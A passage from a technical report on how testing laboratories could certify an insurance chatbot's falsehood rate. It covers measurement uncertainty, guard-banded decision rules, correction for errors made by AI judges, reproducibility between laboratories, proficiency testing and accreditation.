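A laboratory can try to make up the loss by asking each question several times, but this reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the chatbot answering the same question differently on different occasions. In an example of Miller's, taking two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He also advised against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. This advice applies even more strongly to certification, because customers will use the chatbot at its normal setting.

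NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions, and its error bars have to be wider because they allow for the choice of questions. NIST analysed 22 models on three tests and found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An insurer's certificate has to be about generalized accuracy, since customers will ask questions that were not in the test. The error bars are valid only if the test questions are a fair sample of what customers ask.

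NIST suggests fitting a statistical model, called a generalized linear mixed model, that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each AI system is. This gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions. It also separates inconsistent answers to the same question from differences between questions. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to any given question were much more consistent on one of them. An insurer would want to know whether its chatbot's 28 false answers were consistent or occasional errors. A question that the chatbot gets wrong every time may point to a faulty document, which somebody can correct in an afternoon, while occasional errors on many questions are more likely to come from the language model.

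### Decision rules

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to have a decision rule stating how it will account for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) compares the common rules.

The simplest rule, simple acceptance, ignores uncertainty at the moment of decision: a result within the limit passes. When the result is exactly on the limit, the chance that the true value is over it can be as high as 50%. TÜV, a testing company, gives the same warning in its published description of the rule. The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin that puts the pass mark some distance inside the limit. Laboratories usually set its width as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty *U*. For the chatbot, *U* is about 0.53 points if the answers are independent, and ILAC's examples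 then give these pass marks:

| Rule | Guard band | Pass mark | Risk of a false pass at the mark | Chatbot at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | None | 2.00% | Up to 50% | Pass |
| ISO 14253-1 | 0.83 *U* | 1.56% | Under 5% | Pass |
| ILAC's 2009 rule | *U* | 1.47% | Under 2.5% | Pass |
| "3 sigma" | 1.5 *U* | 1.21% | Under 0.16% | Fail |
| "6 sigma" | 3 *U* | 0.42% | Under one in a million | Fail |

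Since the verdict depends on the decision rule, the laboratory and its customer must agree on one before the test, unless the product standard already contains one. The report must then name the rule. ILAC reasons that whoever receives the statement of conformity should choose the rule, because they carry the risk of a wrong statement. This is sensible when a factory sends its own voltmeter to be checked. But the chatbot's laboratory works for the insurer, and a wrong pass harms a patient who wrongly believes that a treatment isn't covered. The truthfulness scheme should therefore set the rule itself.

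A guard band also gives insurers a reason to pay for a long enough test. Under simple acceptance, a chatbot whose true falsehood rate is 2.5% has about an 8% chance of passing a test of 2,000 questions but a 54% chance of passing a test of 100, so its owner has a reason to buy the shorter test. With a guard band that holds the risk of a false pass to 5%, no chatbot can pass a test of 100 questions, because even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the falsehood rate. The shortest test that a chatbot could pass has 149 questions and allows no false answers.

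Simple acceptance is more defensible with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of ILAC's examples, the expanded uncertainty must be less than a third of the limit. For the chatbot, that cap would be 0.67 points. The laboratory meets this condition if the answers are independent, which gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.53 points, but not if they come in groups, which raises it to 0.83.

ILAC also allows verdicts with four grades. With a guard band of *U*, a chatbot measured at 1.7% would get a "conditional pass", meaning within the limit but too close to be sure. This is more informative than a plain pass or fail, but it would work poorly on a public certificate, because few customers would understand the condition and a marketing department would be tempted to leave it out. It would be better to use the middle grades to tell the laboratory to ask more questions, provided that the scheme fixes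 the procedure in advance. Otherwise, an insurer could keep extending the test until the chatbot passed by luck.

### Two ways to be wrong

These rules are based on the guide JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprints as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide distinguishes the consumer's risk, that a bad item passes, from the producer's risk, that a good item fails. With a given measuring method, moving the pass mark reduces one risk only by increasing the other.

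One of its examples is a factory whose machine makes precision resistors, 10% of them outside the specification. The factory measures every resistor and applies a narrow guard band. Of every 100 resistors, 84 pass and only one of those is bad, so the share of bad resistors reaching customers falls from 10% to about 1%. But seven of the 16 resistors the factory throws away are good.

The same calculation applies to a chatbot's share of false answers. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) extends the guide from single measurements to proportions of defective items. It builds on acceptance sampling, which grew out of schemes used by the US Army and Navy in the Second World War. An inspector draws *n* items from a lot and accepts the lot if at most *c* are defective. If a chatbot with a true rate of 2% false answers should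 pass no more than 5% of the time, a test of 2,000 independent answers can allow at most 29 false ones. This pass mark of 1.45% is slightly stricter than the 1.56% in the table because the standard error is larger at a true rate of 2% than at 1.4%.

| True falsehood rate | Chance of passing under simple acceptance (at most 40 false) | Chance of passing with the guard band (at most 29 false) |
|---|---|---|
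| 1.0% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 97% | 48% |
| 2.0% | 54% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 8% | 0.1% |

The insurer would object to the second row, where a chatbot well within the limit fails the guarded test more often than it passes. The insurer can improve the chatbot or pay for a longer test, which narrows the guard band. It seems fair to put that cost on the insurer rather than on customers, because only the insurer can do something about it.

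Göb and colleagues point out that standards define the consumer's risk in two ways, either as the chance that a bad item will pass or as the chance that an item which has passed is bad. The table gives only the first. A reader of a certificate would most like to know the second, which depends on what was submitted. Suppose 100 insurers apply under simple acceptance, and 80 of their chatbots have a true rate of 1.5% while the other 20 are at 2.5%. About 2% of the certificates will go to bad chatbots. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is about a quarter, even though the laboratory has done identical work. A certification body that keeps records of its applicants could estimate this second risk, but in the first years of a scheme it would be guessing.

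Police apply a guard band in the opposite direction when they measure a car's speed. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. An adjudicator who fines an insurer for a chatbot's overall falsehood rate would have similar reasons for caution. Chatbots with falsehood rates close to 2%, on either side, would then deserve neither a certificate nor a fine.

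### Correcting for the judge

JCGM 106 assumes that the laboratory has already corrected the result for every significant systematic error it knows about. In a test of a language model, the obvious systematic error is the judge's.

A judge can fail in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of false answers that it marks false, and its specificity is the share of true answers that it marks true. The observed rate is a mixture of falsehoods that the judge caught and true answers that it wrongly marked:

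observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Applied to the chatbot, it shows how many different situations could produce 28 marks of "false":

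| Sensitivity | Specificity | False answers in 2,000 | Caught by the judge | True answers marked false | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 0.45% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 47 | 28 | 0 | 2.3% |

The first two judges differ by only half a percentage point in specificity, but the estimated true rate of falsehoods more than halves from the first to the second. This happens because nearly all the chatbot's answers are true, so even a tiny false alarm rate produces about as many false alarms as there are real falsehoods. The third judge never raises a false alarm but misses four falsehoods in ten, and the estimate based on its results puts the chatbot over the limit.

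Real judges can be much worse than the first two. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, with a specificity of 0.968. This task wasn't fact-checking, but a fact-checking judge with the same specificity would give a chatbot that never erred a falsehood rate of 3.2%. The researchers measured the specificity on 94 pairs, so its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the insurer's whole limit.

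The correction therefore adds its own uncertainty, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) quantifies. The paper's formula is in effect an uncertainty budget with three components: the choice of test questions, the estimate of sensitivity and the estimate of specificity. Each is divided by the correction's denominator, so a poor judge makes all three larger.

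Suppose specialists have checked the judge on 100 false answers and 1,000 true ones, and found a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.995. If the 2,000 test answers are independent, the three components are 0.29, 0.03 and 0.25 points. They combine to 0.38 points, which puts the upper bound on the corrected rate at 1.6%, so the chatbot passes. Had the specialists checked only 200 true answers, the last component would be 0.55 points, larger than the other two together. The upper bound would be just over 2%, and the chatbot would fail. Asking ten times as many questions would then reduce the combined uncertainty only from 0.63 to 0.56 points.

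Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach the same verdicts by moving the pass mark instead of correcting the result. Their procedure is designed to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a small set of answers marked by people and a large set marked by an AI judge. With this judge, a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would be expected to show 2.3%. The procedure sets the pass mark by subtracting a guard band from 2.3%, to allow for both sampling error in the questions and uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the laboratory knew those error rates exactly, the pass mark would be about 1.7%. It is 1.6% with 1,000 checked true answers and 1.3% with 200, so the observed 1.4% fails only with 200.

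Specialists should therefore spend most of their time checking true answers. Under the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive, they would check more than fifteen true answers for every false one. This is convenient because a chatbot that errs 1% of the time gives very few false answers. A laboratory could write more false answers itself, but invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, and the sensitivity would then look too high.

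Lee and colleagues also asked when it is better to drop the AI judge and spend the same human effort marking test answers directly. For a true falsehood rate of 1.4%, their result implies that a judge equally accurate on true and false answers must be right about 98.7% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they examined beat human marking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but one did on an easier test. Marking short answers about a policy against a key is probably closer to the easier test, but whoever runs the scheme should check.

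The laboratory should also check the judge's errors separately for each chatbot, because a correction calibrated on one insurer's chatbot may not suit a competitor's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on mathematics and biology questions, using other models as judges. He summarised each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology, one judge scored 0.38 when marking the first model's answers and 0.09 when marking the second's. If a tester measured the judge's errors on one model and reused the figures for the other, the comparison could rank the two models in the wrong order, with error bars that made the wrong ranking look certain.

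A specialist could avoid much of the problem with less work by re-marking every answer the judge marked false. There were only 28, which would take at most a day. If 18 were actually false, the confirmed rate would be 0.9%, with no false alarms. As with appeals, the specialist would also have to re-mark a random sample of the other 1,972 answers. Finding no falsehoods in a sample of 1,000 would mean that the judge had missed falsehoods in at most about 0.3% of the answers it marked true. At a limit of 2%, this seems a better use of specialists than a large general calibration of the judge, though it has to be repeated at every test.

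### Limits close to zero

A 2% limit on false answers may be far too lenient for some questions. For example, a scheme might allow only one false answer in a thousand about whether a policy covers emergency treatment abroad.

If the true rate of falsehoods were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 2,995. So a laboratory needs roughly 3,000 answers with no falsehoods before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one answer is false, it needs about 4,700, and if two are false, about 6,300.

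Good chatbots would often fail such a test. One with a true falsehood rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers with no falsehoods. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only 74%.

The judge is an even bigger obstacle. With a specificity of 0.995, it would wrongly mark about 15 of 3,000 true answers false, so a specialist would have to review every answer it marks false. Missed falsehoods are worse, because they can give a chatbot that should fail a perfect score. The answer key needs the same scrutiny, since an error rate of one entry per thousand would equal the limit. For requirements this strict, it may be more practical to have the chatbot quote the relevant clause or pass the customer to a person than to try to certify answers in the chatbot's own words.

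### What evaluators report

Most published tests of language models have fallen far short of this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as reported in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024, so most of them appeared before Miller's advice. It may also have missed tests that companies published without peer review.

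Omitting error bars matters most when a score must meet a threshold. *HiBayES* (2025), a paper on statistical methods for AI evaluation, gives the example of a model that scores 82% where deployment requires 80%. Without an error bar, nobody can tell whether the model really meets the requirement.

Official advice on AI testing is moving toward practices already familiar to accredited laboratories. Besides AI 800-3, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft of AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated tests of language models. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claiming more than their test can support.

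Judge error has received attention more recently. Lee and colleagues note that earlier methods for calculating error bars, including Miller's, assume that the marks are correct. Evaluators who use AI judges still usually publish the raw share of answers that the judge approved, without a correction or an interval. A laboratory that did the same for the insurance chatbot would report how often the judge objected. The table of three judges shows that this figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.45% to 2.3%.

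### What the error bars leave out

A sceptic could object that these calculations make a certificate look more scientific than it is. Error bars on AI tests usually cover only sampling error, while the mistakes that matter come from a bad answer key, a judge that misses certain kinds of error, or the wrong questions. A customer who reads "1.4%, plus or minus 0.5" will think that the tester has accounted for every source of error.

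This is right as a criticism of common practice, and Fiedler's backwards comparison is a good example of a narrow interval around a wrong number. But under the GUM, a laboratory must account for more than sampling error. If it can't estimate a source of uncertainty from repeated measurements, it has to use whatever other evidence it has. For example, if the specialists who checked the judge relied on the answer key, their check can't have revealed the key's own errors. But a check of the key itself that found no errors would limit its error rate to about 0.5%, so the laboratory could assume that these errors shift the result by up to 0.5 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then half the range's width divided by √3, or 0.29 points.

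With the grouped questions and the better-checked judge, the chatbot's budget is then as follows.

| Source of doubt | Evidence | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2,000 answers in 125 groups | 0.46 |
| Falsehoods the judge misses | 100 false answers checked by specialists | 0.03 |
| True answers the judge marks false | 1,000 true answers checked by specialists | 0.25 |
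| Errors in the answer key | 600 entries worked out afresh | 0.29 |
| Combined | | 0.60 |

The corrected rate is 1.0% and the upper bound is 1.99%. The chatbot passes by 0.01 percentage points, and it would have failed if the allowance for the key had been 0.6 points instead of 0.5. A certifier should not give much weight to such a small margin. Doubling the number of groups would lower the bound to about 1.8% if the measured rate stayed the same. According to the budget, that would help more than further work on the judge.

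The budget still omits some sources of uncertainty that the laboratory could not quantify: mistakes that the judge and the specialists share, differences between the test questions and those that customers ask, and the different result that another laboratory might have got. Leaving these out of the total is honest only if the laboratory lists them beside it. The sceptic's objection is therefore a better reason to publish the whole budget, including the sources without figures, than to publish no uncertainty at all, since a bare "1.4%" omits the same sources and the sampling error as well.

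## What accrediting a testing laboratory would show

The chatbot's uncertainty budget did not include how much results might vary between laboratories. One purpose of accreditation is to keep that variation small. Accreditation is weaker evidence that any laboratory's result is correct than that different laboratories would get similar results.

### What the assessors examine

According to the *Testing Laboratory Accreditation FAQs* from IAS, an American accreditation body, a laboratory starts by choosing an accreditation body and defining the scope of its accreditation, which is the list of tests it wants covered.

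Scopes can be very narrow. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for LGC, a British laboratory company, includes counting between 8 and 80,000 copies of DNA in a solution, using a named in-house procedure and a named machine. CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2024), the Chinese accreditation body's certificate for a laboratory at Tsinghua University, restricts one antenna test to frequencies of 0.8 to 18 GHz and antennas smaller than 0.6 metres. Nobody has checked whether the laboratory is just as good with larger antennas.

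The scope for the chatbot's laboratory might be "falsehood rate and share of questions answered, for text chatbots that answer questions about individual health insurance policies, in English, by edition 1 of the scheme's method, for falsehood rates from 0.5% to 10%". The range starts at 0.5% because the judge's false alarms could outnumber a very good chatbot's real falsehoods.

The assessors then look at the method. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that follows a published standard method only to verify that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory that wrote its own method has to validate it, which means showing by experiment that it suits its purpose. Chemists do this partly by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much of it the test detects. The chatbot's laboratory could give a copy of the chatbot an outdated benefits summary, so that it makes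 mistakes in known places, and count how many the test detects. It should also do what chemists call ruggedness testing, which means varying things that shouldn't affect the result, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, and checking whether the result changes.

Assessors also ask who may write questions, overrule the judge and sign reports, and how the laboratory knows these people are competent. The specialist who settles doubtful marks has to understand insurance. Whoever runs the test has to notice if the software has cut off a thousand replies mid-sentence.

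Then the assessors watch a test. A2LA, another American accreditation body, acknowledged in advice on assessments published in November 2026 that few laboratory staff enjoy being watched while they work. An assessor can easily watch a technician measure a kettle, but would learn little from watching a program send 2,000 questions to a chatbot. The assessor would probably learn more by picking twenty difficult answers, having the staff mark them on the spot, and comparing those marks with the judge's.

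An assessor can check the records by picking an old report and asking the laboratory to reconstruct it. For the chatbot, the laboratory would need the exact questions and replies, the versions of the chatbot and the judge, the judge's instructions, and every mark that a person changed. Software logs most of this automatically. But if the judge was a rented model that its developer has since withdrawn, nobody can repeat the marking, so the laboratory needs to have kept the original marks.

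ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality and to reduce those it finds. The insurer's fee is a familiar risk. A newer one is using a judge from the same developer as the chatbot's model, since the two may make the same mistakes.

Accreditation lasts only as long as the laboratory keeps meeting the requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17011, assessors return at least every two years, and a full assessment cycle lasts no more than five. The laboratory would replace its judge more often than every two years. LGC's entry for DNA has a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change a method within agreed bounds without waiting for a new assessment. With a similar arrangement, assessors would examine how the chatbot's laboratory approves a new judge, and the laboratory could then approve one itself.

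### A good laboratory with a bad method

Such an assessment mainly establishes that the laboratory applies its method properly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats this as separate from whether the method can support the claims that people base on it. Suppose the scheme's method requires laboratories to mark answers against the insurer's benefits summary, which still lists twelve physiotherapy sessions when the policy covers nine. A careful laboratory will mark "twelve" true every time and keep perfect records. Five careful laboratories will all agree on the same wrong mark.

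Forensic science has had this problem with bite-mark comparison, which courts had accepted for decades when the US president's council of science advisers concluded in 2016 that it lacked an adequate scientific foundation. More careful examiners would not have helped, because the weakness was in the method itself. Kalkar and colleagues point to reviews of this kind as a model for AI evaluation. They also point to drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration expects data showing that an analytical procedure suits its intended purpose.

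The separation is not complete, because assessors also examine validation, especially when a laboratory has written its own method. But they check whether the method measures the falsehood rate as the scheme defines it. If that definition counts a bare "yes" as true when the customer needs approval first, the scheme's owner is at fault, and a laboratory can still be accredited for measuring accurately under the flawed definition.

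Kalkar and colleagues propose that research bodies and measurement institutes run the validation studies, and that each evaluator justify its choice of method to an oversight body. If no method is reliable enough for a question, the evaluator should say so. That rule seems sensible for the chatbot's laboratory too. It could report on false statements about cover while disclosing that it has no validated way to measure misleading ones.

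The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, has published some guidance on choosing methods, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, explain how the test relates to it, and compare automated marks with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark easily. An insurance test would then have too many questions about deadlines and session limits, and too few about whether an operation counts as medically necessary.

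The guidance does not cover "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A falsehood rate is at least partly a propensity, since a chatbot may be capable of giving the right answer and still give a wrong one. A laboratory testing the chatbot could borrow many of the guidance's procedures, but it would have to look elsewhere for a method of measuring the falsehood rate.

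### The same test in different laboratories

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same item, with the same method, staff and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories test the item by the same method, each with its own staff and equipment. If *s*ᵣ is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, and *s*_L is the standard deviation of the differences between laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation is

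*s*_R = √(*s*ᵣ² + *s*_L²).

Suppose repeated tests of the chatbot have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points within a laboratory, and differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.3. The reproducibility standard deviation, which combines the two, is then 0.32 points. A laboratory working alone would see only the 0.1 and might think its test three times as precise as it is.

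The clearest published comparison of laboratories testing one language model is a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the government group was then called. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% at the American institute, 94.8% at the British one and 89.9% at the Singaporean one.

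The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found they had limited the length of the model's reasoning differently and had used different rules for extracting its final answers. After they fixed this, Singapore's result for the same model rose to 96.2%. The British and American results were still 1.6 points apart, which hardly matters for school mathematics but is most of the insurer's 2% limit.

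On SQuAD2.0, the differences were larger, and nobody had made a mistake. This test asks questions about a passage, including some the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its score combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
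| United States | Detailed instructions tuned to the test, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The British and American scores differ by more than twenty times either institute's error bar. Each institute calculated its error bar for a single way of instructing the model, so the error bars did not indicate what another institute would find.

Testing a deployed chatbot avoids part of this problem, because the insurer has already written the instructions and chosen the settings, and the laboratory should not change them. The laboratory still decides how to phrase the customers' questions, how long a conversation lasts and how to mark the replies. The scheme would have to set written rules for these choices, and a joint test would show whether the rules were precise enough.

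### Judges, languages and settings

The network's later exercises examined other causes of disagreement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and compared an AI judge with human annotators. The third tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran all the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other institutes annotated the results in their own languages. This part of the exercise therefore compares judges and languages, with the laboratory held constant.

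The larger AI judge's verdicts on whether an agent had passed differed from the human annotators' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. The smaller judge's differed in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, they did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

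These figures would be far too poor for a test with a 2% limit, but they come from a harder marking task. Annotators had to decide, for instance, whether an agent had behaved safely if it started on a fraud and then paused to ask a question, and they sometimes disagreed. Checking "nine" against a policy clause is much easier. The differences between languages are more concerning. A laboratory that has checked its judge only in English has little basis for certifying a chatbot in Hindi, so it makes sense for the scope to name the language.

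In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the same baseline tests on two models. They then reworded the agents' instructions, removed tools, changed the temperature and doubled the allowance of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The only clear effect was that one model did worse at higher temperatures. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of these changes did.

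That seems to contradict the 2024 pilot, where minor settings changed a score by more than six points. In the pilot, length limits and extraction rules probably caused correct work to be marked wrong, while the cybersecurity agents already had enough tokens and gained almost nothing from an allowance above a million. A tester can't easily tell beforehand which settings are harmless, which is a good reason for ruggedness testing before the laboratory applies for accreditation.

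Repeatability was also imperfect. One model, given ten attempts at each of 79 tasks on one benchmark, solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts. More repetition in one laboratory would therefore have added little, and it would not have revealed the kind of fault the pilot found in Singapore's set-up.

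### Five laboratories and one chatbot

Proficiency testing makes such comparisons routine. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item to test and scores their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for organisers, and UKAS has accredited LGC as one. ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The usual score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value, which is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation set for the exercise. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or beyond the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. If the results followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the assigned value, only about 5% would fall outside 2 and 0.3% outside 3.

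Suppose an organiser gives five laboratories access to a frozen version of the chatbot, the same 2,000 questions and the same answer key. In the organiser's own run, the chatbot answers every question and specialists find 30 of the answers false, so the assigned value is 1.5%. The organiser sets σ at 0.3 percentage points.

| Laboratory | False answers found | Falsehood rate | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
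| A | 28 | 1.4% | −0.33 | Satisfactory |
| B | 32 | 1.6% | +0.33 | Satisfactory |
| C | 22 | 1.1% | −1.33 | Satisfactory |
| D | 44 | 2.2% | +2.33 | Warning |
| E | 54 | 2.7% | +4.00 | Action needed |

Laboratory E searches its logs and finds that its software cut off long replies, so the judge marked half-finished answers false. It removes the length limit, repeats the test and finds 31 false answers, which gives a *z* of 0.17. Without the exercise, the laboratory might have kept failing good chatbots for years.

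A satisfactory score does not guarantee that a laboratory will reach the right verdict. With a guard band that allows 29 false answers in 2,000, laboratory A would pass this chatbot and laboratory B would fail it, even though the two laboratories have equally good scores. Laboratory C is more worrying. If its measurements are always 0.4 percentage points too low, a chatbot that gives false answers exactly 2% of the time will pass about a third of the time, instead of the 5% that the guard band was meant to allow. An insurer with a mediocre chatbot would therefore have a reason to choose laboratory C.

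The ratings also depend on the organiser's choice of σ. With σ at 0.5 points, laboratory E would have received only a warning and D would have been satisfactory. The organiser should base σ on how accurate a result has to be for a decision at 2%, even if most participants then score poorly.

Organisers who can't establish the right answer often use the participants' consensus as the assigned value. Here the median is 1.6%, which would lower laboratory D's score to exactly 2 and make it satisfactory. Consensus is a particularly poor choice for AI tests, because laboratories may all rent the same model as their judge. If four of the five used the same lenient judge, their results would agree closely, and the laboratory that marked correctly would get the worst score. Having specialists establish the assigned value is expensive but hard to avoid.

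A laboratory can get a perfect *z* despite making errors, if the errors cancel out. One that misses ten falsehoods and marks ten true answers false will still report the right rate. The organiser should also send every laboratory the same set of stored answers and compare the marks one by one. This would separate mistakes in marking from mistakes in running the chatbot, such as laboratory E's.

Laboratories take extra care when they know someone is scoring them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests in routine work where possible. This would be fairly easy with a chatbot, because a cooperative insurer could pose as an ordinary customer and submit one for testing. Until someone organises a formal scheme, laboratories could also exchange test items among themselves. A2LA revised its rules on proficiency testing in 2026 to give more weight to interlaboratory comparisons.

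### Whether any laboratory has this accreditation

We have found no laboratory accredited to test language models' answers, though a national register may list one. A2LA lists programmes for laboratories that test putting greens and cannabis, but none for AI. The nearest case is in Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that the institute has added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring the performance of machine learning, to its accredited scope.

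That specification deals with classifiers, systems that sort things into categories, so it does not fit a chatbot that answers in sentences. It might still be useful for testing the judge, which sorts answers into true and false. For language models, the Standardization Administration of China has published *人工智能 大模型* (2025), which sets out measures and methods for testing how well large models understand and generate content. A laboratory could name this standard in its scope, but it would still have to show that the standard suits questions about insurance.

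Buyers will need to read accreditation claims carefully. BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers performance assessments of language models and mentions on the same page that three accreditation bodies have accredited it. Those accreditations cover its certification of companies' AI management systems, not the performance assessments.

Regulators are also working on their own criteria. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page from 21 October 2026, reports on a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field, be able to assess its risks, and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the company whose model they evaluate. Participants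 suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may change.

The proposal applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category in the EU's AI Act for the most capable models, so it would not cover the insurance chatbot's laboratory. The Commission wants to know whether an organisation is fit to evaluate a powerful model, which may call for new methods, whereas an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory can perform a test that the laboratory has already described in writing. An expert team might do well on the Commission's criteria and still have no repeatable test to list in a scope of accreditation.

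Some of the criteria and institutions needed to accredit AI testing laboratories already exist. ISO/IEC 17025 and 17043 apply to laboratories and proficiency tests of any kind, accreditation bodies already assess against them, and one such body has accredited a laboratory for a machine-learning test. A 2024 European technical report, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, is meant for testing laboratories and accreditation bodies that deal with AI. Taken literally, then, Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 statement that "neither the criteria nor the institutions" to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist is too strong. In context, the statement is about credentials for individual evaluators, but later in the paper they say much the same about standards for evaluators' competence and the validity of their methods.

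An accreditation body could send assessors to the laboratory that tests the chatbot now, but they would have no agreed method for measuring falsehoods, no proficiency scores to look at and few colleagues who had assessed such a test before. They could check the staff, the records and the safeguards for impartiality, but would have to rely on the laboratory's own evidence for much of the rest. Kalkar and colleagues accept this for now. They would approve evaluators in stages, starting with expertise and documented quality management, and require validated methods once these exist.

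For insurance chatbots, the wait could be fairly short, because the right answers come from a contract. A proficiency exercise like the one with five laboratories doesn't require accreditation. It needs only a chatbot frozen at one version, some specialists and a few laboratories willing to have their results compared. It would be a better first step than an accreditation programme, because nobody yet knows how much the laboratories' results would differ.

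## Which questions a certificate covers, and what happens when use differs

A falsehood rate describes a chatbot's answers to a particular population of questions, and a different population would give a different rate. If five laboratories put the same 2,000 questions to a chatbot and get the same result, they have not shown that customers ask questions like those.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of query. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) reports that Axlerod, a chatbot that helps insurance agents look up customers' policies, answered 1,118 of 1,200 test queries correctly, or 93%. It was right about a policy's billing plan 99.3% of the time and about automatic payments 99.0% of the time, but it found the right policy number only 80.7% of the time. The 93% figure gives the four kinds of query equal weight. If 70% of agents' queries were about policy numbers and the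 rest were evenly divided among the other three kinds, accuracy would be about 86%. The testers drew the policies at random from the company's live database but chose the kinds of query themselves, so the test represents the company's policies better than it represents its agents' work.

### How TÜV Austria defines the population

The testing and certification company TÜV Austria and researchers in Linz have been developing a method for certifying AI systems since 2019, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025). The method follows Nessler (2023), who argued in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a trustworthy system needs a precisely defined domain of application, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent random samples from that domain.

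The definition of the domain has three parts:

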